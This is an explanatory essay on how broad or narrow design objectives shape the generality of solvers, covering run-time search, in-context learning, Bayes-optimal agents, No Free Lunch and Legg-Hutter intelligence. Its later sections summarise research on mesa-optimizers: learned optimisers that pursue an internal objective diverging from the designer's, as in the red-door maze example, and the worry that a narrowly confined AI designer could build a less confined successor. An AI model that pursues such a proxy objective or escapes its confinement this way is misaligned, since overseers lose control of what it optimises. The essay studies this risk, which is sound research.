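# How the breadth of a design objective affects the generality of the solvers it produces

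## Design objectives, solvers, and what makes a solver general

A design objective is the rule by which a design process scores candidates, including the cases on which it tests them. Engineers use such a rule when they compare prototypes. Gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network's weights step by step to reduce an error, also uses one. Natural selection fits the definition more loosely, with reproductive success as the score. A more recent example is an AI system that writes programs and keeps the ones that pass its tests. A *designer* is any process of this kind, and a *solver* is the finished product, which may be a program, a controller, a trained network or a rule for learning.

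Some solvers do one job under one set of conditions. Others cope with conditions that their designer never tested, and a few get better at a job while doing it. Whether a broad objective produces more general solvers than a narrow one depends on what the objective requires and on what "general" means, since the word covers several abilities, and a solver can have some without the others.

### A delivery planner, in one city and in many

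A courier company uses a program to plan its deliveries. Each morning the program receives a list of addresses and parcel sizes and must return a route for every van. Each morning's list is an *instance*, a particular case for the solver to handle. Operations researchers call this the vehicle routing problem. Every route starts and ends at the depot, each customer gets exactly one visit, and no van carries more than its capacity. The usual aim is to keep the total travel cost low. The problem is NP-hard, which in practice means that no known method always finds the best plan without the computing time growing extremely fast as stops are added.

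Suppose the designer scores candidate planners on a single city, with test mornings drawn from the company's past orders. The probabilities with which instances turn up in testing form the *evaluation distribution*, and this distribution is fixed if the same probabilities hold once the planner goes to work. Under a fixed distribution a planner can get by with remarkably little. *Approximation Algorithms for the A Priori Traveling Repairman* (2019) treats an extreme version, in which the designer chooses one master tour τ through all the possible addresses before any orders arrive:

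$$\min_{\tau}\ \mathbb{E}_{A\sim\Pi}\,[\,\phi(\tau, A)\,]$$

Π is the distribution of daily order lists, A is one day's list, and φ is the cost of serving that list by following the master tour. In the repairman version, the cost is the sum of the customers' waiting times. Each day the driver follows the tour and skips addresses without orders, so nobody has to solve that day's instance from scratch, and the drivers learn the route. This kind of solver is a *stored policy*, a fixed mapping from inputs to actions that the designer worked out in advance.

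If the designer scores the planners on cities they have not seen, the master tour is worthless, because its streets do not exist there. A candidate must be able to produce a sensible plan from a new map. Greenberg, Sielski and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Vehicle Routing via AI-Initialized Genetic Algorithms*, tested a planner in this way with real data. They trained a network on e-commerce orders from the centre of São Paulo to propose rough route plans quickly. A genetic algorithm then kept a population of plans, recombined and altered them, and retained the better ones. On São Paulo problems with 500 customers, the combination found plans within one second that were as good as those a leading genetic solver took more than ten seconds to find from a random start. The researchers then applied the network, without retraining, to Rio de Janeiro, where the customers are spread differently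 and a large bay interrupts the roads near the centre. It still gave the genetic algorithm a useful head start over 256 test problems.

The genetic algorithm would have worked in Rio anyway. As Greenberg and colleagues point out, standard solvers of its kind treat each instance separately and make no use of earlier ones, so they carry nothing over from São Paulo. The network, however, could fail in a new city. The *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) observes that networks for this problem typically train on narrow distributions and may overfit, meaning that they learn peculiarities of the training cases. Even when the problem stays the same, a network can do worse with a different number of stops, a different spread of customers, or tighter constraints. Much of the earlier research also trained and tested networks on synthetic cities, where the trip from A to B is always as long as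 the trip back. In *RRNCO*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) assembled distances and travel times for 100 real cities, where one-way streets and traffic make the two trips differ. Any such difference between the conditions a solver was designed for and those it is used in is called a *distribution shift*.

The subject matters for safety because the designer of the planner could itself be an AI system. Suppose a company confines a capable AI system to writing route planners and scores its work on past orders from one city. The system's activity is narrow, but the planner it writes might contain a search procedure or a learning rule that works on much besides parcels. A system confined to narrow design work might therefore produce a successor that is less confined. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) raised a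 closely related worry about gradient descent. They call a learned algorithm a *mesa-optimizer* if it searches internally for outputs that score well on an objective represented inside it, and they warn that the designer's safety properties may not transfer to such a product. They use natural selection as an illustration, though they do not expect the analogy to survive close scrutiny. Selection for reproduction produced people, who build computers and sometimes decide to have no children. Some proposals for restricting AI designers rely on the assumption that narrow objectives reliably produce narrow solvers, in which case limiting the objective would also limit the successor.

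### Three meanings of "general"

A planner may be called "general" because it gives good routes across many different cities. This is *wide competence*, and it depends only on results, whether the planner computes its routes or retrieves stored ones.

The solver may also count as general because it uses *run-time search*, which means it works out each plan from scratch by comparing candidate routes for that morning's list until its time runs out.

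The planner may also improve with use. Suppose a bridge closes on Tuesdays and the map does not show this. Comparing routes on the map cannot reveal the closures. Differences like this, which affect the right action but are missing from the input, are *hidden variation*. A planner that reads the drivers' reports and starts to avoid the bridge on Tuesdays shows *run-time learning*. Search makes more use of information the solver already has, whereas learning depends on information that arrives during the job. Both are *run-time optimisation*, as opposed to work the designer did beforehand.

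Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, define learning purely by behaviour. Take a function that receives N worked examples together with a new question, and returns an answer:

$$\left(\{x_i, y_i\}_{i=1}^{N},\ x'\right) \mapsto y'$$

The function is a learning algorithm if its answers y′ get better as N grows. For the delivery planner, the examples might be past trips with their actual durations, and the question might be how long a trip will take this morning. The definition doesn't depend on how the function improves. Kirsch and colleagues separately ask how far an algorithm generalises, meaning how well it performs on new instances, tasks or datasets. Combining whether an algorithm learns with how far it generalises gives four cells, and the delivery planner can illustrate each one.

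| | Does not improve with more examples | Improves with more examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Does well only on tasks like those it has seen** | *Task memorisation*: the planner replays good tours for the cities on which the designer scored it. | *Task identification*: after a few trips the planner recognises which of the familiar cities it is in, and then uses what it has stored about that city. |
| **Does well on unseen tasks too** | *Zero-shot generalisation*: given any map, the planner does well on the first morning, and no better on the hundredth. | *General-purpose learning*: the planner may start badly in a strange city, and it improves there as reports come in. |

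Both questions are matters of degree. In experiments by Kirsch and colleagues, networks moved from memorising to task identification to general learning as the number of training tasks grew. Task identification is the cell most likely to mislead, because someone who tested such a planner only in familiar cities would see its scores rise with experience and might well conclude that it could adapt to any city. They would have to test it in an unfamiliar city to find out that it can't.

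The table has no place for search. A planner that spends a minute comparing routes and a network that names a route at once can both do well in a new city on the first morning, so both land in the zero-shot cell. Beren Millidge, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, supplies the missing distinction. A direct optimiser receives an instance x and looks for the best action for that instance, by whatever score R applies:

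$$a^*(x) = \arg\max_a R(a, x)$$

Tree search in chess is the standard example. The program unrolls the possible moves from the current position and picks the best line it can find, building the whole tree for a single move. An amortised optimiser does its work earlier. The designer gathers instances together with good solutions s(x), then fits a function f with adjustable parameters φ so that its outputs come close to those solutions, with L as the measure of the error:

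$$\phi^* = \arg\min_\phi \mathbb{E}_x\, L\big(f_\phi(x),\, s(x)\big)$$

An amortized solver handles each new instance by evaluating a function already fitted to a set of solutions. Gathering those solutions and fitting the function takes a lot of computation, but each use takes little, so the solver saves computation overall if it is used enough times. It is called "amortized" because the initial computation is spread over those uses.

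Direct and amortised optimisers differ most when the instance is unlike the training data. A direct optimiser can keep improving with more computing time, and it may find actions unlike any it has taken before. An amortised optimiser depends on how well its fitted function extrapolates. More computation during design fits that function more closely to the pattern in its data, which may not contain the best solution. Many working systems combine the two. In AlphaGo, the Go program that Millidge cites, a learned network suggests promising moves and a tree search examines them. The São Paulo planner similarly uses an amortised network to feed a direct genetic search.

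A mesa-optimizer is a direct optimiser that the designer found while looking for something that scored well. AlphaGo's tree search is also a direct optimiser, but programmers wrote it by hand, so it is not a mesa-optimizer.

Neither scheme measures how fast a solver learns. François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, separates skill at a task from efficiency in acquiring skill. Skill reveals little about a system if it comes from knowledge that programmers put in or from an enormous amount of practice. Chollet proposes judging how efficiently a system gains new skills, taking into account the scope of the tasks, how hard it is to generalise to them, what was built into the system and how much experience it needed. *ARC-AGI Series*, a page from the organisation behind the benchmark that grew out of Chollet's paper, simplifies this to how quickly one can learn new skills.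 Chollet also distinguishes the "intelligent system" from the "skill program" it produces for a given task, much as one would separate a designer from its solver, and on this view a skill program can be excellent at its task yet completely rigid.

Two planners might reach the same daily cost in Rio, one after three days of reports and the other after three months. An objective that scores only the final week rates them equally. An objective that adds up the costs from the first morning gives the faster learner a better score, and gives a still better score to a planner that started with knowledge of Rio.

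*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, questions Chollet's definition. One speaker doubts that the sprawling everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skill, but accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. The other had always thought of intelligence as a capacity, whereas Chollet describes a process. This disagreement matters little for comparing solvers, because one can measure how fast a planner learns a city without settling what intelligence is.

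A solver can acquire a skill without weeks of training or a permanent change. In Chollet's own benchmark, ARC, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *PotARCin* (2026) explains that the demonstrations are the experience and the inferred rule is the skill, so the solver acquires the skill within a single puzzle. It then asks whether the solver can reuse the rule across closely related applications, since one correct answer may not show a robust grasp of it.

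### The definitions on hard cases

A thermostat turns the heating on when the room falls below a set temperature and off again when the room is warm enough. It receives constant feedback but doesn't learn from it, because its response to a cold room never changes. It does not search either. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar point about a bottle cap, which keeps water in without running any optimisation, although the person who designed it did optimise. Yet one model of thermostat works equally well in a stone cottage and a glass office, so it is competent across many buildings, though only at one very small task. By contrast, a device that records when the occupants come home and uses this to start the heating beforehand does learn.

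A **lookup table that covers every input** is the purest case of competence without the ability to search or learn. Suppose the courier serves 50 addresses, each of which may or may not have a parcel on a given day. There are 2⁵⁰ possible sets of deliveries, about 1.1 quadrillion, and a table could in principle list the best routes for each and never make a mistake. Chollet gives a smaller example, a program that plays tic-tac-toe by running through all the possibilities. He declines to call its success generalisation because the game involves no uncertainty for the program or its maker.

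The table is harder to classify if its input includes every driver's report so far and each row holds the answer that an excellent learner would have given after that history. Its answers then improve with experience, so it is a learning algorithm by the behavioural definition of Kirsch and colleagues. Hubinger and colleagues, however, define optimisation by internal structure and hold that a tabular model can never be a mesa-optimizer. Under these definitions, the same table can learn without containing an optimiser.

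The definitions still work in practice because there are too many possible histories for any designer to fill in a table of them. Two mornings' order lists allow 2¹⁰⁰ histories, about 10³⁰, and thirty mornings allow 2¹⁵⁰⁰, without counting the drivers' reports. A solver of feasible size that improves over all those histories therefore has to compute something from them.

A **portfolio** is a set of specialised solvers with a rule for choosing among them, and it is much closer to something a designer would build. *SATzilla* (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, 2011) describes a portfolio for satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the whole formula true. No SAT program is best on every formula, and one that is fastest on some can be dramatically slower than its rivals on others. A designer who keeps only the program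 with the best average therefore discards programs that would be faster on some formulas.

SATzilla keeps several programs for solving SAT formulas and chooses among them for each new formula. Its designers first collect training formulas that represent the ones they expect, pick programs whose running times on those formulas are relatively uncorrelated, and run every program on every training formula. They also choose features of a formula that are quick to compute, and use regression to predict the logarithm of each program's running time from those features. When a new formula arrives, SATzilla first runs a couple of programs briefly, which solves the easy formulas. If the formula remains unsolved, it computes the features, predicts how long each program would take and runs the one with the best prediction. If that program crashes, SATzilla runs the next best. In the 2007 SAT Competition,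 which drew more than 30 entrants, SATzilla won three gold medals, one silver and one bronze.

SATzilla is competent across a wide range of formulas, and its component programs search. But it does not learn from one formula to the next, because its regression is completed before the competition starts and is not updated as it solves formulas. Many SAT programs record new constraints that they deduce from dead ends, which specialists call clause learning. Under the distinction between search and learning, this counts as search because the formula already implies those constraints.

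A conventional chess engine searches extensively at run time. It can handle positions that no one has ever seen, but it can only play chess. It does not learn from its games, so it can fall into the same trap repeatedly until someone updates it. Millidge notes that a tree-search program needs only the rules and a great deal of computing, whereas an amortised chess player would have to see millions of games. Both might choose the same move in most positions, so their results would not show which kind was playing. Knowing how engineers built a network is not enough to tell either, because the network may have learned to do some search, which one can find out only by examining its internals.

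A **language model with frozen weights** can learn, by the definition of Kirsch and colleagues, because its answers improve as examples accumulate in the prompt. Given three lines of an invented notation, each with its translation, a capable model will translate a fourth. The weights also stay fixed in Kirsch and colleagues' own tests, so frozen weights alone do not make a model a stored policy. The weights encode a procedure for learning, and the prompt supplies the data. How far the learning generalises depends on how strange the notation is, because if the training text contained something close to it, the model may only be identifying a familiar task.

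Such a model also has very wide competence. It can do a kind of search, too, by writing out intermediate steps before answering. Millidge called early prompting methods of this sort a very basic form of direct optimisation. Reasoning models do much more of it, and *PotARCin* reports that they have since nearly saturated the first version of ARC. So a frozen model can have all three kinds of generality at once, though it loses what it learns from a prompt when the conversation ends, unless something outside the weights keeps the text.

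Wide competence does not imply learning. A courier company could score its planners on a hundred known cities and pick one that does well in all of them, but that planner might only store a master tour for each city and look it up by name. Nor does learning imply wide competence, since a planner that notices only closed bridges still learns, within a very small range. High scores over many cases therefore don't show whether the designer has found a solver that learns or one that retrieves stored solutions. Which kind it is depends on whether a stored solution for every case would fit in memory, how much effort it would take to work those solutions out beforehand, and whether the right action depends on facts, like the closed bridge, that nobody could have stored.

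## What makes an evaluation broad

A courier company could make its test of route planners broader in several ways. It could score each planner on a million mornings instead of a hundred. It could add cities with rivers and one-way streets, leave bridge closures off the map, or keep some cities secret until the final test. It could also judge every planner by its worst city. Each change makes the test more demanding in some sense, but the changes favour different planners.

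### Five properties of an evaluation

The number of instances has a limited effect on how broad an evaluation is. Testing on a million mornings in São Paulo rules out a table with a row for each morning, but a master tour that does well on a thousand typical mornings will do about as well on the rest.

An evaluation's breadth depends more on how much its instances differ than on how many there are, and the differences matter only if they call for different actions. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter give an extreme case in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They use "environment" for whatever a solver interacts with, including the rule that determines its rewards, and imagine one full of intricate relationships that gives the maximum reward whatever the solver does. Every solver is optimal there, including one that does nothing. Adding variety of this kind lengthens the test without changing which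 solver scores best.

Where instances do need different actions, the solver may be able to read the difference from its input, like the name of a city, or the difference may be hidden, like the closed bridge. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) makes a related point with mazes. An agent trained to find rewards in one maze learns the way through that maze, while an agent trained on many mazes from a broad class learns a strategy for exploring new ones. Training on many mazes teaches exploration because the agent has no map. With a map, it could plan its path before moving.

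What the designer knew about the test also matters. Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski proposed that an agent is intelligent if it excels at all established tests of human intelligence. Legg and Hutter reply that such tests rely on the assumption that the test-taker is not a bundle of algorithms, each written for one type of question. That assumption is safe for a person or an ape, but a computer might be such a bundle, and could earn a respectable IQ score while being nearly useless at anything else. Keeping the questions secret does not entirely solve the problem, because a designer who knows the types of question can still write an algorithm for each one. To force a more general solution, the examiner has to keep some of the types secret too.

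Finally, the designer has to turn many scores into one. Most designers take an average, which ignores how much the scores vary. Ortega and colleagues warn that strategies chosen by their average are brittle when the designer's model of the world is wrong. They suggest changing the weight of each instance during training according to how well the current strategy performs. If the designer keeps adding weight to the instances the strategy handles worst, the combined score moves from measuring average performance towards measuring worst-case performance.

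### Fixed is not the same as narrow

An evaluation distribution is narrow if nearly all its weight falls on instances that need similar actions, even if the distribution changes over time. For example, a courier whose customers gradually move towards the suburbs faces a narrow but changing distribution.

An evaluation can also draw its instances from a distribution that is fixed but very wide. Ortega and colleagues describe an example from algorithmic information theory. A universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, runs a program written by tossing a fair coin for each bit, and the solver must predict the machine's output one bit at a time. A program of length *l* always has probability 2⁻ˡ, so the distribution never changes. Yet this simple rule gives some chance of appearing to each of the infinitely many sequences that a computer can produce, from alternating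 zeros and ones to the binary digits of π.

Even a single unchanging source can behave like a mixture of many. Suppose a deterministic process with finitely many internal states produces an endless stream of data, and a designer keeps training a network to predict it. If the network's memory also has finitely many states, at least one of them must recur over and over. If we cut the stream at each recurrence, the network starts every piece with the same memory, but the process may be in a different state each time, and the network has no access to that state. For the network, the pieces are therefore like separate instances from different sources, and training it to predict them can produce a procedure for learning. Ortega and colleagues call this spontaneous meta-learning. They note that the designer cannot easily control what the network learns in this way, and they consider this an open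 problem in AI safety.

### The best solver for a mixture

Let θ stand for a kind of environment, P(θ) for the weight that the evaluation gives it, and V_θ(π) for the score that solver π can expect there. A designer who averages is looking for

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{\theta} P(\theta)\, V_\theta(\pi)$$

Nothing in the formula says that the best solver must learn. If the input states θ, a solver can use a separate policy for each kind, and its total score is as high as if a specialist had handled every kind:

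$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{\theta} P(\theta)\, V_\theta(\pi) = \sum_{\theta} P(\theta)\, \max_{\pi} V_\theta(\pi)$$

A portfolio achieves this, provided there is room to store all the specialists.

If θ is hidden, the equation generally fails, because a solver that has seen the same things in two kinds of environment has to respond in the same way to both. It can only act on its evidence. Write *h* for the history of its actions and observations so far, and P(h | θ) for the probability that kind θ would have produced those observations in response to those actions. Bayes' rule then gives the updated weights, and the best action is the one with the highest expected score under them:

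$$P(\theta \mid h) \propto P(\theta)\,P(h \mid \theta), \qquad a^*(h) = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{\theta} P(\theta \mid h)\, Q_\theta(h, a)$$

Here Q_θ(h, a) is the solver's expected total score from now on if the kind is θ and the solver takes action *a*, then follows the best strategy for the mixture. A solver that follows this rule is *Bayes-optimal*. Because Q includes later scores, an action can be worth taking just for what it reveals. A planner might send an early van over a doubtful bridge to learn whether later vans can use it.

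For pure prediction, the rule says to average the forecasts of all the hypotheses, weighting each by its updated probability. Ortega and colleagues caution against reading this as a fixed average, since the weights move with every observation. Their simplest example is a coin with an unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely. After *n* tosses with *k* heads, the best forecast for the next toss is

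$$P(\text{heads}) = \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

which is 1/2 before any toss and 4/5 after three heads in a row. Ten tosses can come out in 1,024 different orders, but the order makes no difference to the forecast, so a predictor needs only eleven memory states to tell all the relevant cases apart at that point. When the researchers trained a small network on such sequences, its memory settled into a grid of states that looked strikingly like a table of head and tail counts. The network then made its forecasts without any further change to its weights. Training on sampled sequences had already fitted the updating procedure, so the learning rule itself was amortised.

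Some problems don't allow this kind of compression. Ortega and colleagues note that if no two histories can share a memory state, the number of responses the designer must fit grows exponentially with history length.

The weights also limit a predictor's extra loss on a rare kind. Suppose a predictor loses −log₂ *p* bits when it gives probability *p* to what happens. Its total loss is then at most log₂(1/P(θ)) bits more than that of a predictor that knew the kind θ from the start. For a kind with a weight of one in a thousand, that is about 10 bits, however long the sequence runs, but there is no such limit for a kind with zero weight.

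### An example with two gates

Suppose a depot has two gates, A and B. Each morning one gate, equally likely to be A or B, is locked for the whole day. Ten vans leave one after another, and the planner scores 1 for each van it sends to the open gate.

If the planner receives a notice identifying the locked gate, it needs a two-line rule: use B when A is locked, and A when B is locked. This rule scores 10 out of 10. If there is no notice, but each driver reports back before the next van leaves, the planner can guess for the first van and then send the rest through the gate that works. Its expected score is 9.5, with half a point from the first van and nine from the others.

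| | Always uses gate A | Reads the notice | Switches if a driver finds the gate locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Notice and reports, ten vans** | 5 | 10 | 9.5 |
| **Reports only, ten vans** | 5 | – | 9.5 |
| **Neither, ten vans** | 5 | – | 5 |
| **Reports only, one van** | 0.5 | – | 0.5 |

The two kinds of day differ as much as possible because they require opposite actions, but learning adds 4.5 points in one row and nothing in others. With a notice, the learner does worse than the two-line rule because it uses a van to find out what it could have read in the notice. With a single van, the report comes too late to use.

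Changing the weights brings out the difference between the average and the worst case. If the probability that A is open is *p*, with *p* at least one half, and *T* vans leave, then always using A expects *pT*, while a learner that starts with A expects *p* + (*T* − 1). The learner is ahead by

$$(T-1)(1-p)$$

With ten vans and A open on 99 days in 100, the learner's average score is 0.09 of a point higher than the fixed rule's. A designer who judges by the average might well prefer the fixed rule, if only because it's simpler. But on the day A is closed, the fixed rule scores 0 and the learner scores 9, so a designer who judges by the worst day will choose the learner.

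The learner in this example only has to remember which gate to use next, and it would not help with a third gate. In the terms of Kirsch and colleagues, it does task identification, because it only determines which of two familiar kinds of day this is. Hidden variation can therefore reward improvement with experience even when very little improvement is required.

### What networks trained on mixtures learn

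The formula describes the best possible solver, which a real designer may fail to find. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) checked what gradient descent finds on 14 tasks whose best solution is known. In ten tasks, a network had to predict the next observation, such as a coin toss or the roll of a loaded die, without knowing the odds. The other four were two-armed bandits, in which the solver repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts and must divide its turns between finding out which is better and using the one that seems better. Each episode lasted 20 steps and had a new hidden parameter drawn from a fixed distribution.

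The trained networks made forecasts virtually indistinguishable from those of the Bayes-optimal solvers, and collected about the same reward on the bandits. For each task, ten training runs that began differently converged on much the same behaviour. In the episodes shown as illustrations, the networks also kept performing well for 30 steps, although they had trained on only 20.

Mikulik and colleagues then compared the memory states of the trained network and the Bayes-optimal solver. They fitted a translator from each solver's states to the other's and tested whether a translated state led to the same output. Translation worked well from the trained network to the Bayes-optimal solver but was less accurate in the other direction. The researchers suspect that the networks keep separate records of histories that the Bayes-optimal solver merges, such as heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads.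 The evidence from memory states is weaker than the evidence from behaviour, since even untrained networks often matched the Bayes-optimal states about as well as trained ones. This is probably because a large random network gives every history a distinct memory state, from which a translator can recover almost anything.

These problems were small and chosen because they have exact solutions. The result holds only if the network can represent the best strategy and training reaches it. Mikulik and colleagues say that either condition may fail on harder tasks, and that it's unclear what kind of suboptimal solver training would then produce. Still, the experiments show that a designer can obtain a learner from a fixed distribution just by hiding the parameter and scoring the whole episode.

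### When every problem counts equally

In the depot example, suppose that someone tosses a coin before *every* van to decide which gate to lock. A day then has 1,024 equally likely patterns of locked gates instead of two, so by a simple count this evaluation is far broader. The variation is still hidden, and the drivers still report back. But the learner's expected score falls from 9.5 to 5, the same as for the planner that always uses A, because reports from earlier vans don't help predict which gate will be locked for later ones.

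Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a general result of this kind. They consider a finite set of candidate answers and a function *f* that gives each candidate a score. An algorithm *a* examines the candidates one at a time, and may use the scores it has seen to choose where to look next. After *m* different candidates it has a list of scores, d. The theorem says that for any two algorithms

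$$\sum_{f} P(d \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_{f} P(d \mid f, m, a_2)$$

where the sum runs over every possible function. If all problems count equally, no algorithm has a better average than any other, and this includes random guessing. An algorithm that climbs towards higher scores finds the maximum no sooner, on average, than one that always heads downhill.

If there are three candidate routes and each is either good or bad, there are eight possible problems. Suppose an algorithm tries the first route and finds it good, which leaves four problems. The second route is good in two of them and bad in the other two, and so is the third. The split is the same if the first route is bad, so neither result helps the algorithm choose which route to try next.

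The theorem counts only how many candidates an algorithm examines and doesn't account for computing time. It also concerns averages, so it doesn't settle worst-case comparisons. One algorithm might beat another by a lot on a few problems and lose to it by a little on many. Wolpert and Macready wrote that very little was known about such cases at the time.

Making some problems more likely than others is not enough on its own to escape the theorem. Wolpert and Macready point out that the result still holds if each candidate's score is drawn independently from the same distribution. Suppose each route has a 90% chance of being bad. Problems with many bad routes are then more likely than problems with few, but finding one bad route still gives no information about the next. For one algorithm to do better than another, some scores must give information about others.

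When they do, an algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the weights:

$$P(d \mid m, a) = \sum_{f} P(d \mid f, m, a)\, P(f)$$

Wolpert and Macready interpret this as a geometric alignment between the algorithm and the distribution of problems. They argue that years of research on the travelling salesman problem have produced algorithms aligned with the instances researchers care about, even though the distribution of those instances would be hard to write down. They add that knowing only that *some* structure exists does not justify choosing a particular algorithm. Training on samples is one way around this problem. Ortega and colleagues explain that a solver can then learn suitable assumptions from the data without anyone stating them.

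The theorem matters in practice only to the extent that real problems resemble a uniform draw from all possible ones, and they almost certainly do not. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues this using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. Nearly all long sequences have no program much shorter than themselves, so a uniform average is mostly over noise, and such data are extremely uncommon in practice. The paper argues that real learning problems share a good deal of structure, that the built-in tendencies of neural networks suit this structure, and that a preference for simple answers is enough for learning on data of low complexity.

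### When simple environments count most

Legg and Hutter built that preference into the weights. They wanted to formalise intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They could not weight the environments equally, since there are infinitely many, and they rejected the idea of including every possible probability distribution partly because most would have little structure for a solver to learn. Their measure covers all computable environments whose total reward is at most 1:

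$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu(\pi)$$

K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of environment μ, and V_μ(π) is solver π's expected total reward there. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 20 more bits to describe counts for about a millionth as much. The formula is the earlier mixture with these weights. The distribution is fixed and about as wide as a computable one could be, and the solver is not told which environment it is in.

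Under this measure, a simple learner scores higher than a strong specialist. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, with a program that records the rewards that followed each action after each observation. The program takes the action with the best record 90% of the time and a random action otherwise. Deep Blue excels in one fairly complex environment, which has a small weight, and fails to exploit even trivial patterns in others. The learning program gains a little reward in many environments, including the simple ones that have most of the weight.

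More elaborate solvers score higher still. In one environment, the solver earns a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one. The table-keeper misses this pattern because it doesn't store its last action, but a version with a longer memory finds it. Another environment is a playground slide, where resting at the bottom gives a small reward. Climbing gives none, but sliding down on the next step gives a much larger one. A program that maximizes only its next reward stays at the bottom, so the measure rewards planning ahead as well as learning.

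The solver with the highest possible score is a theoretical agent called AIXI. It considers every computable environment, weights each one by its simplicity and its fit with the history so far, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI as learning by eliminating programs inconsistent with its history. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute K, the Kolmogorov complexity used to measure simplicity. For the same reason, the measure defines intelligence but can't be used directly as a test. Applying it would require approximating K and sampling the environments.

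Its weights also depend on the choice of universal machine, because the length of the shortest program depends on which machine runs it. Legg and Hutter knew that changing the machine could change which of two solvers ranks higher, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent solvers and simple machines. They relied on the fact that a change of machine alters each weight by at most a constant factor, but that factor can be huge. If one machine needs a 100-bit program to imitate another, the weights can differ by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, later showed that an unlucky or adversarial choice of machine makes AIXI misbehave drastically, and they concluded that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective". *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt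 to judge intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, as a reason for these particular weights.

Leike and Hutter also proved that every policy is Pareto optimal across the class of all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. This includes a planner that always uses gate A, since some environment rewards doing so. So even a class that contains every computable environment does not favour learners until its environments are weighted. Learning helps when enough of the weight falls on environments where early experience is informative about what comes later, such as a depot where the same gate stays locked all day.

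## The argument that varied tasks favour optimisation at run time

Learning helped in the two-gate depot because the planner could not know in advance which gate was locked. Hubinger and colleagues argue in section 2.1 of *Risks from Learned Optimization* that varied tasks can favour optimisation at run time even when the solver can see everything about its instance. A designer with limited resources can prepare good answers for a few kinds of instance, but for thousands of kinds it may do better to build a solver that works out its own answers.

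### Optimisers produced by optimisers

Hubinger and colleagues chose "mesa", from the Greek for "below", as the opposite of "meta". A meta-optimiser sits above another optimiser, like a program that tunes the settings of gradient descent, while a mesa-optimiser sits below the process that produced it, such as gradient descent. The term refers to the whole trained network, not to a separate agent inside it.

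There are then two objectives. The designer scores candidates by the design objective, also called the *base objective*. The solver compares its own options by a *mesa-objective*, which no programmer wrote. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained in mazes where every door happens to be red, and rewarded for reaching a door. In these mazes, an agent that looks for routes to red things earns the same reward as one that looks for routes to doors. In a maze with blue doors and a few red objects, the agent that looks for red things may navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door.

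### Who does the optimising

The argument begins with a hypothesis that any given level of performance requires a minimum amount of optimisation. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the set of policies still under consideration, so picking the best of 1,024 routes takes 10 bits. Guaranteeing a level of performance means ruling out every policy that falls short of it, which takes some minimum number of halvings.

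How to count bits is less obvious for gradient descent, which adjusts a network without halving anything. Readers raised this in the comments when Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues posted the argument on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. One suggestion was to take the share of all possible parameter settings that do at least as well as the trained network. If one setting in a million does at least as well, training has supplied about 20 bits. Parameters vary continuously, so the answer depends on how one measures that share. The bits in the argument are therefore closer to a way of thinking than to a measured quantity.

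Either the designer or the solver can do the optimisation a task requires. A designer can put all its effort into selecting finely tuned rules of thumb, or put some of it into building a solver that selects its own actions. A designer who tunes a route planner for 200 cities has to divide the work among all of them, whereas a planner that compares routes in Rio can spend all its time on Rio. The planner can also respond immediately to a city nobody foresaw, while the designer can only revise the planner afterwards.

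### The toy model

Hubinger and colleagues turn this into a formula. Suppose there are N types of instance, and each needs a completely distinct policy. The designer has P bits of optimisation to spend, an amount roughly proportional to the number of training steps. Building a solver that can do x bits of its own optimisation costs f(x), and the designer divides what remains equally among the N types. The best choice of x is

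$$x^* = \arg\max_x\ \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x, \qquad P - f(x) \ge 0$$

The paper does not specify f. For illustration, let P = 10,000 and f(x) = x², so that each extra bit of run-time ability uses up more of P than the last. The total is then highest at x = N/2, up to a limit of x = 100, which uses all of P.

| Types of instance (N) | Bits supplied at run time (x) | Bits of tuning per type | Total per instance | Total with no run-time optimisation |
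|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4,999.5 | 5,000.5 | 5,000 |
| 20 | 10 | 495 | 505 | 500 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

At N = 20, run-time optimisation supplies 2% of the total, and at N = 200 it supplies all of it. One extra bit of run-time ability helps with all N types, so adding it is worthwhile as long as it takes the designer fewer than N bits, and the designer stops where f′(x) = N. The total per instance still falls as N grows, so the solver for 200 types is the weakest on any one type even though it optimises the most at run time.

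A larger budget also reduces the share of optimisation done at run time. If P is a million instead of 10,000, the best x at N = 200 is still 100, but tuning adds 4,950 bits per type and the run-time share drops to 2%. This agrees with a remark by Hubinger and colleagues about the models of 2019. Developers used vastly more computation to train those models than to run them, so it generally made sense to do most of the optimisation during training.

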